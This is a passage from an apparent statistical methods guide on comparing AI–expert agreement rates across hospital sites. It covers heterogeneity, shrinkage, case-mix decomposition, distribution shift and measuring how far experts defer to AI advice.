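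I² depends heavily on how many cases each site has, so an I² of 82% doesn't by itself mean that the sites differ a lot. Suppose five other sites have 20,000 cases each and rates of 82%, 82.5%, 83%, 83.5% and 84%. Their I² is 89%, higher than that of the original five, although their rates span two points instead of 22. Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues make the same point about treatment effects in *Basics of meta-analysis*. An I² of 50%, they explain, could go with effects that range from 40 to 60 or from 10 to 90.

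High I² values are also normal for this kind of data. *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (Higgins and López-López, 2025) cites an overview of 134 analyses of disease prevalence in which the median I² was 96.9%. Higgins, who helped devise I², and López-López recommend reporting the standard deviation between sites instead when the aim is to describe how much the sites differ.

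### Estimating how much sites differ

A random-effects model estimates that standard deviation. It treats each site's long-run rate as a draw from a distribution of rates, usually on the logit scale, which is the natural logarithm of the odds. A rate of 50% has a logit of 0, and 90% has a logit of 2.20. Working with logits keeps every estimate between 0% and 100%. For site i, the model is

ln[p_i/(1 − p_i)] = μ + u_i, where u_i has mean 0 and variance τ²

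Here μ is the average logit and τ² is the between-site variance. A simple way to estimate τ² starts with each site's observed logit, whose sampling variance v_i is 1/agreements + 1/disagreements. Each site gets a weight w_i = 1/v_i. Next, Q is the weighted sum of squared distances from the weighted mean, which here is 21.7, close to the 22.7 from the chi-square test. With k sites,

τ² = [Q − (k − 1)]/[Σw_i − Σw_i²/Σw_i] = 17.7/115.7 = 0.153

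The between-site standard deviation, τ, is therefore 0.39. Averaging the sites with new weights, 1/(v_i + τ²), gives μ = 1.48, or 81.4%. If the model is right, about two-thirds of sites have long-run rates between 75% and 87%.

Five sites are too few to estimate τ² precisely. Another standard method, restricted maximum likelihood, gives 0.22. *Random-effects meta-analysis via generalized linear mixed models* (2025) shows that the usual normal approximations can bias the results when their assumptions fail, and proposes a correction for analyses with few studies.

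Researchers disagree about the best scale. Barker and colleagues prefer a transformation called the double arcsine, partly because logits cause problems when rates are close to 0% or 100%. *Per-Patient Polyp Detection Rate of Colon Capsule Endoscopy*, a 2026 analysis of studies with 10 to 4,878 participants, instead fitted a logit model directly to the counts. The model was chosen because it can handle zero counts without an artificial correction, and because converting double-arcsine results back to percentages can be unstable when study sizes vary widely. Since agreement studies also vary widely in size, the logit model seems the better default.

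### Shrinking the extreme rates

The model also gives a better estimate of each site's long-run rate. On the logit scale, the estimate is a weighted average of the site's own result and the overall mean, and the weight on its own result is τ²/(τ² + v_i). Small sites have a large v_i, so their estimates move furthest towards the mean.

| Site | Cases | Observed rate | Weight on its own result | Shrunken rate |
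|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 90.0% | 0.73 | 88.1% |
| 2 | 200 | 82.5% | 0.82 | 82.3% |
| 3 | 200 | 75.0% | 0.85 | 76.0% |
| 4 | 40 | 67.5% | 0.57 | 74.1% |
| 5 | 500 | 84.0% | 0.91 | 83.8% |

The gap between sites 3 and 4 shrinks from 7.5 points to two.

Shrinkage makes sense because an extreme result is usually partly luck, and luck tends not to repeat. In an example from Spiegelhalter and colleagues, Taunton and Somerset NHS Trust had 37 cases of the hospital infection MRSA in one year and 23 in the next. The government used 23 as the baseline for the trust's targets. The trust had 40, 41 and 38 cases in the following three years, and missed its target in three years out of four. Shrinkage would have given the trust a higher and fairer baseline.

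However, shrinkage can make a small site with a serious problem look ordinary. The estimate for site 4 is based on the assumption that the site resembles the others unless there is evidence otherwise in its own cases, and 40 cases provide little evidence. If there is another reason to suspect a problem there, the observed rate and its wide interval are a better guide to whether to investigate.

### Predicting the rate at a new site

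A hospital about to adopt the AI may want to know what agreement rate to expect. The pooled rate of 82.6% has a 95% interval of 80% to 85% if all sites have the same long-run rate, but that assumption has just failed. According to *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, ignoring such differences makes the interval too narrow. The random-effects mean of 81.4% has an interval of about 75% to 87%, but this interval is only for the average site.

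A prediction interval describes the likely long-run rate at one new, comparable site. On the logit scale, it is

μ ± t√(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of μ (0.198 here) and t comes from the t distribution, which allows for the small number of sites. With k − 1 degrees of freedom, as in *Antibody–drug conjugates in advanced small-cell lung cancer*, t is 2.78 and the interval runs from 56% to 94%. A shortcut in *Studies of the symptom dyspnoea* uses μ ± 2τ, which gives 67% to 91%, but it ignores the uncertainty in μ and τ. With only five sites, the wider interval is more honest.

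An agreement rate of 65% at a new site would therefore be well within the range suggested by these five sites. That rate could still be unacceptable, because the interval only describes how much sites vary.

### Overdispersion

In a funnel plot of very large sites, almost every site can look like an outlier. With 20,000 cases per site, the 95% limits are only half a percentage point either side of the pooled rate, so a site that differs from that rate by one point falls well outside them. Statisticians call this overdispersion, meaning that the rates vary more than chance and a few unusual sites can explain. Common causes are poor adjustment for case mix and many small differences in how sites work.

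One remedy multiplies the sampling variance by a factor φ. The analyst can estimate φ by measuring each site's distance from the pooled rate in standard errors, then averaging the squares of those distances. For the five sites, φ is 22.7/5, or about 4.5, so the limits become about 2.1 times as wide and all five sites fall inside the 95% limits. Another remedy adds the between-site variance to the sampling variance, so the limits barely narrow further at large sample sizes, as REF's *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions* describes.

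The correction can make a big difference. Pavlou and colleagues found a φ of 4.39 when they compared death rates after heart surgery at 41 hospitals. The uncorrected funnel plot flagged several hospitals, and the corrected one flagged two. The corrected plot and two random-effects models flagged three hospitals between them, but only one was flagged by all three methods.

Once the limits are corrected for overdispersion, a site falls outside them only if it differs from the average by more than sites usually do, rather than just by more than chance would explain. If most sites have the same problem, the corrected plot will flag none of them.

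Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, tested how alike the unflagged sites really are, using deaths at 88 Dutch intensive care units. They measured the differences with the median odds ratio. For two similar patients at two randomly chosen units, this is the typical ratio of the higher odds of death to the lower, and a value of 1 means no difference between units. A formula in *Using multi-level regression to determine associations and estimate causes and effects* calculates it from the between-site variance:

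median odds ratio = exp(0.675 × √(2τ²))

Even among units within the ordinary 95% limits for the year, the ratio was 1.13 (95% interval 1.10 to 1.15) after adjustment for how ill the patients were. Some units stayed near the upper limit year after year without being flagged. The ratio for agreement at the five invented sites is 1.45.

### Experts within sites

So far, the calculations have treated the 200 cases as independent. But if four doctors decide 50 cases each, and one of them disagrees with the AI unusually often, that doctor's habits affect a quarter of the site's cases.

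A multilevel model separates the two sources of variation. For a case that expert j decides at site k, the log-odds of agreement are

μ + u_k + e_jk

where u_k is the site's departure from the average and e_jk is the expert's departure from the rest of the site. The model estimates a variance for each. It needs a record of which expert decided each case, and several experts per site, since a site with only one expert cannot show whether the site or the expert is unusual.

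Ignoring variation among experts makes the differences between sites look more significant than they are. Suppose five identical sites have four experts each, and experts' long-run agreement rates have a standard deviation of eight points. The site averages would then have a standard deviation of 8/√4, or four points, even before sampling error. With 50 cases per expert, the chi-square test would give a significant result more than half the time instead of 5% of the time. If the experts in the worked example varied this much and judged about 50 cases each, accounting for that variation would raise the p-value from 0.0001 to a little over 0.1, which is weak evidence that the sites themselves differ.

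Variation between experts can exceed variation between sites. *Variation in plasma calcium analysis in primary care in Sweden* examined how often doctors ordered a blood test. The median odds ratio was 1.95 between doctors and 1.65 between health centres, so differences between doctors made up nearly two-thirds of the combined variance. In *Bridging the experience gap*, an AI study with 48 physicians and 20 scenarios, differences between participants accounted for about 40% of the variance in accuracy scores.

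Other research on omitted levels is less clear-cut. *Households, the omitted level in contextual analysis* describes studies in which the apparent effect of neighbourhoods on children's health fell substantially once researchers also accounted for schools. Its own data on Indonesian households within districts did not show whether leaving out households made districts look more or less important. One likely reason is that differences between households average out when a district has many of them, but four doctors are too few for this to happen.

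Agreement studies often don't account for similarities among decisions made by the same doctor. *Assessing the decision quality of artificial intelligence and oncologists of different experience* found that a Chinese breast cancer AI agreed with doctors in 5,107 of 6,372 decisions (80.1%), and used chi-square tests to compare groups. These tests treat each decision as independent, so they overstate the evidence to the extent that the same doctors made many of the decisions. *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement* (2026) instead models variation among readers and among image areas before calculating how often readers would agree with the AI.

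Experts' habits should count as a site difference for some decisions but not others. A patient choosing a hospital today will be treated by its current doctors, so those doctors' habits matter whatever their cause. But a manager deciding whether to change the hospital's rules or retrain two doctors needs to separate the hospital's influence from the doctors' own habits.

### How many cases are needed

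To compare two sites with long-run rates p₁ and p₂, averaging m, the number of independent cases needed at each is

n = [1.96√(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]²/(p₁ − p₂)²

Each site needs about 250 cases to give an 80% chance of detecting a gap between agreement rates of 85% and 75% at the 5% significance level. A ten-point gap takes fewer cases to detect when the rates are near 100% (140 per site for 95% against 85%) and more when they are near 50% (about 390 for 60% against 50%). A five-point gap, 85% against 80%, takes about 905 per site. Comparing all ten pairs among five sites, with a Bonferroni correction, raises the requirement for 85% against 75% to about 425 per site.

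A real problem at a small site can easily go undetected. If site 4's long-run agreement rate were ten points below the pooled rate, the rate in a sample of 40 cases would fall below the lower 95% limit only about 40% of the time. With 200 cases, it would do so more than 90% of the time.

When each expert judges several cases, the required number of cases grows by a factor of 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where c is the number of cases per expert and ρ is the share of the variance that lies between experts. If the standard deviation between experts is eight points, ρ is about 0.045. With 50 cases per expert, the requirement then rises from 250 cases to about 800, which takes 16 experts. With ten cases per expert, it rises to only 350 but takes 35 experts.

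Adding more cases does not make up for having too few experts. With four experts per site and the same eight-point variation among them, the gap between two sites has a standard error of at least 5.7 points, however many cases they judge. A ten-point gap is less than twice that, so it would not be statistically significant.

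## Adjusting for differences in the cases

A site that sees more hard cases will have a lower agreement rate, even if the AI and the experts behave the same way there as at other sites. The resulting gap can be far too large to be due to chance. *Use and accuracy of decision support systems using artificial intelligence*, a review, describes a study of gastric cancer in which Watson agreed with the tumour board on 77% of cases at stage I, 74% at stage II, 52.5% at stage III and 48% at stage IV. Suppose two hospitals both have these rates, but 60% of patients at the first are at stages I and II, compared with 20% at the second. If each hospital's early cases divide evenly between stages I and II, and its late cases between III and IV, the first will report about 65% agreement and the second about 55%.

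Unfamiliar cases can also make agreement differ between sites. An AI that learned from few elderly patients may give bad advice about them everywhere, and a hospital with an older population will get more of it. The review *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* covers several breast cancer studies in which agreement was significantly lower for patients over about 70 or 75.

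Analysts need to check which cases are hard, because the obvious guess can be wrong. In *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, a study of 250 patients in Shanghai, Watson agreed with the doctors least often at stage II (83%) and most often at stage III (94%). The stage II figure was low because agreement was only 72% for rectal cancers, compared with 94% for colon cancers. A hospital that adjusted for stage but not for tumour site would miss this difference.

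### Four kinds of shift

Distribution shift covers several problems that need different remedies. In the usual notation, X is the information about a case that the AI receives, and Y is the right answer.

In a covariate shift, the mix of cases (X) differs between sites, but the right answer for any given X does not. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on younger patients and used on older ones. If the training data include some older patients, developers can retrain the model with more weight on them.

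In a prevalence shift, or label shift, the right answer is yes more often at one site than at another, but the yes cases look the same everywhere. Suppose a symptom occurs in 80% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. At a site where 10% of patients have the disease, a patient with the symptom has a 47% chance of having it. At a second site, where 40% of patients have the disease, the chance is 84%. An AI built at the first site would underestimate the risk at the second, but its developers could correct this by adjusting its probabilities to the local prevalence.

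When sites record data differently, the same patient would produce different data at each one. In an invented example from Butler and colleagues, a model that predicts sepsis does badly at a second hospital, and reweighting the data to match the new patients barely helps because the two hospitals use different monitoring equipment. The remedy is to calibrate the measurements.

Sites can also differ in what staff choose to measure. Jeanselme, Peek and colleagues point out in *DeepJoint* (2022) that doctors order tests based on how worried they are, so the choice and timing of tests carry information about the patient. An AI could learn that a missing blood test means low risk, and then fail at a hospital that rarely runs the test. In the data, this would look like a change in both the cases and how the answer depends on them.

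The last kind, concept shift, is a change in which answer (Y) the same case (X) calls for. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) names two causes: different standards of care and unrecorded patient characteristics, such as genetic changes in a tumour. *Real world study for the concordance between IBM Watson for Oncology* gives an example of different standards of care. Watson matched a Chinese hospital's treatment in 121 of 165 lung cancer cases (73.3%). In 28 of the mismatches, doctors had used one of two drugs that regulators had approved in China but not in the United States. Counting close substitutes for those drugs as matches would raise agreement to 90.3%.

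A correction for one kind of shift may not work for another. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) states that methods for correcting scanner differences fail when the real difference is in prevalence. Butler and colleagues add that several shifts usually happen at once in healthcare.

### Standardising by hand

The simplest adjustment is to sort cases into types and compare the sites within each type. In an invented example, experts at site A agree with the AI 20 percentage points more often than experts at site B.

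| | Site A: share of cases | Site A: agreement | Site B: share of cases | Site B: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 80% | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| Hard cases | 20% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| All cases | 100% | 88% | 100% | 68% |

We can find out how much of the gap comes from case mix by giving site A the same mix as site B and keeping A's agreement rate on each type of case. A's overall rate would then be 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74%. This is 14 points below its actual rate, which leaves six of the 20 points in the gap unexplained.

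The analyst could equally start with site B and give it A's mix of cases. B's rate would then be 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 50 = 86%, a rise of 18 points, which leaves only two points of the gap unexplained.

Both calculations are correct. The share of hard cases is 40 percentage points higher at site B than at site A. Agreement is 35 points lower on hard cases than on easy ones at site A, and 45 points lower at site B, so the difference in case mix accounts for 14 points using site A's agreement rates and 18 using site B's. The two results differ by four points because site B has more hard cases and the AI also agrees with experts less often on hard cases there. An analyst can attribute those four points to either difference.

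Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer, published a formula in 1955 that splits them equally. If w is a type's share of the cases and r is its agreement rate, the gap is

Σ(w_A − w_B)(r_A + r_B)/2 + Σ(r_A − r_B)(w_A + w_B)/2

The first sum, the part that case mix explains, is 0.4 × 95 − 0.4 × 55, or 16 points. The second, the part due to different agreement on similar cases, is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10, or four points. Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which would give 14 points for case mix, two for different agreement and four for the interaction.

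The weights should depend on the question. If site A is about to take over B's patients and wants to know how its agreement rate will change, the 14-point answer is the relevant one. Kitagawa's average is a reasonable default when neither site is a natural starting point.

With more than two sites, it is easier to apply every site's rates to one common mix of cases. If 60% of the cases in that mix are easy, site A scores 81% and site B 77%. But the adjusted gap is ten points times the share of hard cases in the mix, so it could be anything from zero to ten points. Each site should therefore publish its rates for each type of case alongside the adjusted figure. Here, these rates show that the sites agree with the AI equally often on easy cases and differ by ten points on hard ones.

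Adjustment also reduces the number of cases behind a comparison. If each site reported on 200 cases, the raw gap of 20 points would be far larger than chance could plausibly explain. But the gap on hard cases would be based on 40 cases at A and 120 at B, and its 95% interval would run from about −8 to 28 points. Site A would have to collect about 1,950 cases to get the 390 hard ones needed to detect such a gap reliably.

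### Adjusting for several variables at once

Sorting cases by age, stage, tumour type and general health soon produces groups with almost nobody in them. The Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which two economists developed separately in 1973 to study wage gaps, uses regression instead. The analyst codes each case as 1 for agreement and 0 for disagreement, and fits a linear regression on the case variables at each site. The explained part of the gap is then

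Σ(x̄_A − x̄_B) × b

where x̄ is the average of a variable at a site and b is its coefficient. The rest of the gap comes from differences between the two sites' coefficients, including their intercepts. The analyst again has to choose between A's coefficients, B's and an average of the two.

Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) explain in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that the two methods give identical answers when the outcome is yes/no, every variable consists of separate categories, and the regression is an ordinary linear one. A regression on the easy/hard label alone, with averaged coefficients, would therefore give 16 and four points again. Kitagawa's method has the practical advantage of needing only the proportions in each category, so hospitals can compare themselves without exchanging patient records.

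### Comparing the cases that two sites share

Machine-learning researchers have built similar tools for cases where X is too complicated to sort into types, usually to explain why a model's accuracy fell when it was used in a new place. The same calculations work for agreement rates if the analyst counts disagreements with the local expert instead of errors.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a method called DISDE (distribution shift decomposition). It compares two sites only on the kinds of case that both of them see. For agreement rates, the steps are:

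1. Calculate the agreement rate at each site.
2. Pool the cases and train a classifier to guess which site each case came from. For a case with features x, let π(x) be the estimated probability that it came from site B.
3. Weight each case at site A by π(x) and each case at site B by 1 − π(x). Cases that could have come from either site count most, and cases typical of only one count little. If the sites supplied different numbers of cases, divide every weight by (1 − α)π(x) + α(1 − π(x)), where α is B's share of the pooled cases.
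4. Calculate the weighted agreement rate at each site. These are the two sites' rates on the shared cases.
5. Take the differences between successive rates, going from A's own cases to the shared cases and then to B's own cases.

For the sites in the example, the shared mix works out at 64% easy and 36% hard.

| Cases | Whose agreement rates | Overall rate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A's | Site A's | 88.0% | |
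| Shared | Site A's | 82.4% | −5.6 |
| Shared | Site B's | 78.8% | −3.6 |
| Site B's | Site B's | 68.0% | −10.8 |

The first and last changes come from differences in the cases and total 16.4 points. The middle change, 3.6 points, is the difference in agreement on similar cases. Both figures are close to Kitagawa's.

Cai and colleagues tested the method on problems where they knew why accuracy had dropped. They trained a model on census data from West Virginia to predict whether people had jobs, but left out education. Its accuracy was about 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. DISDE attributed 6.29 points of the drop to a change in how the answer depended on the case, and 0.78 and 1.35 points to the two terms for differences in the cases. This was correct, because people with identical inputs differed in education. Adding education to the inputs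 raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

In another test, they trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and applied it to the general population. DISDE attributed 17.21 points to cases that were rare or absent in training, and almost nothing to the other terms. Retraining on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were merely overrepresented in the training data, reweighting alone raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

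The result depends on how the analyst describes the cases. Cai and colleagues also compared two models that classified land use from satellite photographs, each using its own learned summary of the images. Both lost about seven points of accuracy on newer images from a different mix of regions. For the standard model, DISDE attributed all the loss to differences in the cases. For the second, which had been trained to make old and new images look alike, it attributed 5.29 points to a change in how the answer depended on the summary. The training had made the cases look more similar without making the model more accurate.

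### Finding the variables and groups behind a gap

A hospital that learns its cases explain most of a gap will want to know which cases. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies*, address this in two stages. In the first, they replace one site's data with the other's in sequence, starting with baseline variables such as age and sex, then the remaining case variables given the baseline ones, and finally the link between cases and answers. Each step's contribution to the gap is the change in accuracy it produces. Because the link changes last, the method measures its effect on the second site's cases. For sites A and B, it would attribute 14 points to the cases and six to the link between cases and answers.

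The second stage scores individual variables. Accuracy may fall sharply for some kinds of patient and hardly at all for others, and a variable scores highly if changing it alone reproduces this pattern. The score depends on which other variables have already changed, so the method uses Shapley values, which average the score over every order in which the variables could change. Kitagawa's formula likewise averages over the two possible orders of its two components, which is why it gives 16, the average of 14 and 18.

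Feng and colleagues applied this to a model that predicted whether patients would return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% for one hospital's general patients and 53% for its heart failure patients. Most of the drop came from differences in the cases. Comparing averages was little help, because nearly every variable differed between the two groups. The decomposition identified two diagnoses, one for drug-induced or toxic conditions and one for mental and substance use disorders in remission. The hospital's doctors found this plausible, since more than 80% of its heart failure patients reported current or past substance use.

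In Feng and colleagues' second example, a model trained in Nebraska to predict who had public health insurance was 84% accurate there and 66% accurate in Louisiana. Unlike in the first example, most of the drop came from a change in how the answer depended on the case, and income was the most important variable. They suggest that the cost of living may differ between the states, so that the same income means different things.

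An average can also hide a group for which the AI does much worse. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called SHIFT for finding such groups. The user first sets the smallest group and the smallest drop in performance that would matter. SHIFT then searches part of the data for a group that meets both thresholds and tests the result on the rest, so that a chance finding does not count as evidence. If it finds a group, it tests whether a change in a few variables could explain the drop.

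Singh and colleagues moved a readmission model from an academic hospital to one that serves mainly poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1% on average, but by 15.4% in a group that made up 41.8% of the new hospital's patients. The leading explanation was the number of earlier emergency department visits. Their method flagged this number both as a change in the cases and as a change in how the answer depended on them. They then found that the two hospitals had extracted the number from their records differently. After they corrected this, the change in the cases no longer produced a significant drop in any group.

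This is the most useful result of the three for a hospital with an unexplained gap, because it led to an inexpensive repair that would not have been apparent from an average. However, the second stage of SHIFT flags a variable when the data do not rule it out as an explanation. A small study will rule out very little, so it may flag many variables.

SHIFT and the earlier method also differed on the drop between Nebraska and Louisiana. Under SHIFT, demographic variables could account for it, while the 2024 analysis ranked income first. The two studies used different samples. The 2024 method also treats demographics as baseline variables and does not score them individually, so they could not have appeared in its ranking. An analyst should therefore try more than one grouping of the variables before acting on a ranking.

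Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026), in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution*, study changes in how the answer depends on the case. Their method, SGShift, keeps the original model and adds a correction for the new site. A penalty on the size of the correction keeps the number of variables in it small, and those variables are the ones whose link to the answer seems to have changed. One version adds artificial copies of the variables. The copies have no real connection to the answer, so they show how often the method selects a variable by mistake.

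Lyu and colleagues found that on three medical datasets, corrections using less than a third of the variables recovered 90% of the lost performance. In one of them, which covered COVID-19 patients, respiratory failure became less strongly associated with hospital admission after the Omicron variant arrived. Reweighting for case mix recovered at most 15% of the loss. They think there were probably too few cases for reweighting to work well, so the 15% may understate how much case mix mattered. They also tested 87 pairs of US states in which a model did worse after moving from one to the other. Corrections using fewer than half of the variables were enough for all 87 pairs, and many pairs needed fewer than 5%.

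A method like SGShift, applied to agreement, might show that a hospital's doctors disagree with the AI mainly on patients over 75 with kidney disease. A reviewer would then know which files to open.

### When two sites share few similar cases

All of these methods need similar cases at both sites. If site B had no easy cases, it would have no agreement rate on them to compare with A's 95%. Cai and colleagues say that DISDE is invalid if the two sites have no cases in common.

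Slight overlap is more dangerous because the software still produces a number. Suppose that ten of site A's 200 cases could equally well have come from site B, so that π(x) is 0.5, and that for the other 190 it is 0.01. The ten cases would carry 72% of the weight. A standard measure of how much information weighted data contain is the effective sample size:

(Σ weights)²/Σ(weights²)

After weighting, 200 cases would provide about as much information as 19 equally weighted ones. The comparison would also describe an unusual group of patients, perhaps the sickest at a local clinic and the healthiest at a specialist centre, and might not apply to other patients.

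Regression can hide a lack of overlap between sites. An Oaxaca–Blinder analysis will extend a straight line from the ages that one hospital treats to the ages that only the other treats, without warning that the first hospital has no patients of those ages. Analysts should report the effective sample size at each site and how accurately the classifier can tell the sites apart. If the classifier is almost always right, they should limit their conclusions to the kinds of cases that both sites see or not adjust at all.

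### What the unexplained part contains

When Y is a test result or an outcome, a change in how Y depends on the case reflects the cases themselves. In an agreement study, Y is the local expert's decision, so any difference between the experts also looks like a change in the right answer. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) describes the same problem in training data. A model trained on radiologists' hand-drawn outlines of tumours learns to reproduce how they draw rather than the true anatomy.

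The ten-point difference between sites A and B on hard cases could come from model failure, practice variation, evaluator bias or a mixture of them, because any of these would produce the same table.

The unexplained part also includes any difference in the cases that nobody recorded, as *Decomposing mental health inequities* notes of the Oaxaca–Blinder method. For example, B's hard cases may be harder than A's. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* uses Kitagawa's method to compare deaths among women and men, and cautions that the decomposition is arithmetic and does not identify a mechanism. The same is true of decompositions of immigration officers' overrides.

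The explained part may also include harm to patients. If the AI gives bad advice on hard cases everywhere, patients at site B will receive more of it, and the calculation will attribute the effect to case mix.

Researchers can sometimes divide the unexplained part further if they know who judged each case. In *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025) studied software that outlines brain lesions. They used scans of 53 people with multiple sclerosis from four centres and outlines by seven experts. When they trained the software on one expert's outlines and tested it on another's, differences between experts accounted for a 7.4% loss in performance and differences between scans for 1.6%. When they tested it at a new centre, scans accounted for 6.5% and experts for 2.6%. The pattern makes sense, but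 the spread around each figure was larger than the figure itself. The method also cannot show which expert was right, which requires outcomes or another reference standard. Having experts from both sites judge the same cases can show how much the experts differ.

### When adjustment hides a real difference

Adjustment can also remove a difference that matters if the sites record the variable used for adjustment differently. Cancer staging is an example, which Butler and colleagues call the Will Rogers phenomenon. A more sensitive scan finds small tumours that an older one would miss, so some patients move from an early stage to a later one although their health has not changed. A hospital with better scanners will therefore seem to have sicker patients.

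Suppose two other sites, E and F, have identical patients, 60% of them easy cases and 40% hard. Agreement at F is ten points lower on both types, so the real difference is ten points. But staff at F label half of their easy cases as hard.

| | Site E | Site F, true difficulty | Site F, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases: share and agreement | 60%, 95% | 60%, 85% | 30%, 85% |
| Hard cases: share and agreement | 40%, 60% | 40%, 50% | 70%, 65% |
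| Overall agreement | 81% | 71% | 71% |

With the recorded labels, F seems to have many more hard cases than E and to agree with the AI more often on them. Kitagawa's formula therefore attributes 8.25 of the ten points to case mix and only 1.75 to different agreement on similar cases, when the correct figures are zero and ten. An analyst who trusted the adjustment would conclude that F had almost no problem.

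The risk is greatest with variables that depend on local judgment, such as severity scores, suspected diagnoses and the choice of tests. Age is safer because every site records it in the same way. For the others, the sites can have one person grade a random sample of cases from both sites without knowing where each case came from. That person would label about 40% of the sampled cases from site F as hard, compared with 70% in the site's own records.

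## Measuring how far experts follow the AI

Two sites with the same AI, similar cases and equally good experts can have different agreement rates because their experts use the advice differently. When experts see a recommendation before deciding, the agreement rate includes both cases where they would have made the same decision anyway and cases where they changed their minds to follow the AI.

The earlier example of 10,000 cases shows how much this can matter. The AI was wrong in 1,000 cases and the experts in 1,250, and they agreed 80% of the time when working independently. Suppose three hospitals have this AI and experts of this quality. At the first, experts who disagree with the AI switch to its answer 80% of the time. At the second, experts don't read the AI's recommendation. At the third, experts write down their own decision before seeing the AI's, and switch in 20% of disagreements.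 Experts at the first and third hospitals are as likely to switch when the AI is wrong as when it is right.

| Hospital | Agreement rate | AI errors that experts avoid, out of 1,000 | Final decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts defer | 96% | 175 | 89.5% |
| Experts ignore the AI | 80% | 875 | 87.5% |
| Experts decide first | 84% | 700 | 88.0% |

The observed agreement rate is a + (1 − a)f, where a is the agreement rate without the advice and f is the share of disagreements in which experts switch to the AI's answer.

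The hospital that defers makes slightly better decisions than the others, because this AI is more accurate than the experts. But its experts accept most of the AI's errors, so its decisions would worsen the most if a software update made the AI less accurate. The problem would also be hard to detect from its agreement rate, which would fall only from 96% to 92% if agreement without the advice fell from 80% to 60%.

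Very high agreement can therefore be a warning sign. The AI's 1,000 errors are 300 missed cases and 700 false alarms, while the experts' 1,250 are 900 missed cases and 350 false alarms. Even if these errors overlapped as much as possible, the experts would miss 600 cases that the AI catches, and the AI would raise 350 false alarms that the experts avoid. Without deference, the AI and the experts would disagree in at least 950 of the 10,000 cases, so their agreement rate could not exceed 90.5%. An agreement rate of 96% is possible only if the experts sometimes defer. An evaluator who can estimate the accuracy of the AI and the unaided experts can do the same check at a real site.

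### Four ways to measure influence

The least intrusive method is to run the AI silently, so that it makes a recommendation for every case but nobody involved in the decision sees it. An analyst later compares the recommendations with the experts' decisions. This measures agreement without influence, which is 80% at all three hospitals. The AI's influence is then the change in agreement after launch, provided that the cases and staff stay the same. If several sites launch on different dates, the analyst can subtract from this any change over the same months at sites where the AI is still silent.

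The main drawback of a silent period is that nobody benefits from the AI's advice during it. Small effects also take many cases to detect. By the formula given earlier for comparing two rates, detecting a rise from 80% to 84% would take about 1,450 cases before launch and as many after.

Recording each expert's decision before and after the advice requires far fewer cases, because each case serves as its own comparison. In 300 cases at the third hospital, experts would at first disagree with the AI about 60 times and then switch in about 12 of those, a switching rate of 20% with a 95% interval of 12% to 32%. The records also show which experts switch and on which cases and, with a reference standard, whether the switches were improvements.

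This method takes up experts' time, and it can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. Experts who have committed to an answer may defend it, so they may follow the advice less often than experts who see the advice immediately. A second look can also change a decision by itself, which is one possible reason agreement rose so much when the Manipal tumour board reconsidered its disagreements with Watson. Having experts reconsider a random sample of cases without advice would show how often this happens.

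Randomly withholding the advice measures its influence under more normal working conditions. The software produces a recommendation for every case but hides it in some of them, for example half. With 1,000 cases in each half, the hospital that defers would have about 96% agreement when experts saw the advice and 80% when they did not, a difference of 16 points (95% interval about 13 to 19). Because chance decides which cases get the advice, case mix or a change in staff is unlikely to explain the difference.

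Hiding the advice in some cases leaves some patients or defendants without advice that might have helped them, which may be hard to justify if the AI is known to be good. Experts may also learn the AI's habits and apply them when the advice is hidden, which makes its influence look smaller than it is. The result is an average, so if some experts follow the AI and others react against it, their effects partly cancel out.

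When nobody has planned an experiment, an analyst can sometimes use a sudden change in the tool instead. This takes little extra work and uses real decisions, but the analyst has to show that nothing else relevant changed at the same time. It also measures only the effect of that change, which may differ from the effect of having the tool at all.

### Kentucky: a recommendation without new information

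In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) studied a sudden change in Kentucky's courts. After an arrest, a court officer phoned a judge, who took a few minutes to decide whether the defendant had to post money to leave jail. The officer could tell the judge the defendant's risk level, which was based on a checklist worth up to 24 points. Scores of 0 to 5 were low risk, 6 to 13 moderate, and 14 or more high.

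In June 2011, a new state law began recommending lenient bail, meaning release without posting money, for all defendants at low or moderate risk. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and left the checklist unchanged. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

Before the law, judges set lenient bail in 31% of low- and moderate-risk cases. The law raised this share by about 15 percentage points relative to high-risk cases. Judges therefore agreed with the new recommendation a little under half the time, but about a third of those matches would not have happened without the law.

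Some of that rise may have come from the risk levels themselves, because the law also required judges to consider them. To separate the two effects, Albright compared similar defendants with scores close to 14, on either side of the cut-off. After the law, lenient bail was 12.7 percentage points more common just below the cut-off than just above it. The gap was already 6.5 points before the law, partly because judges treated "moderate" differently from "high". Subtracting that earlier gap leaves 6.2 points.

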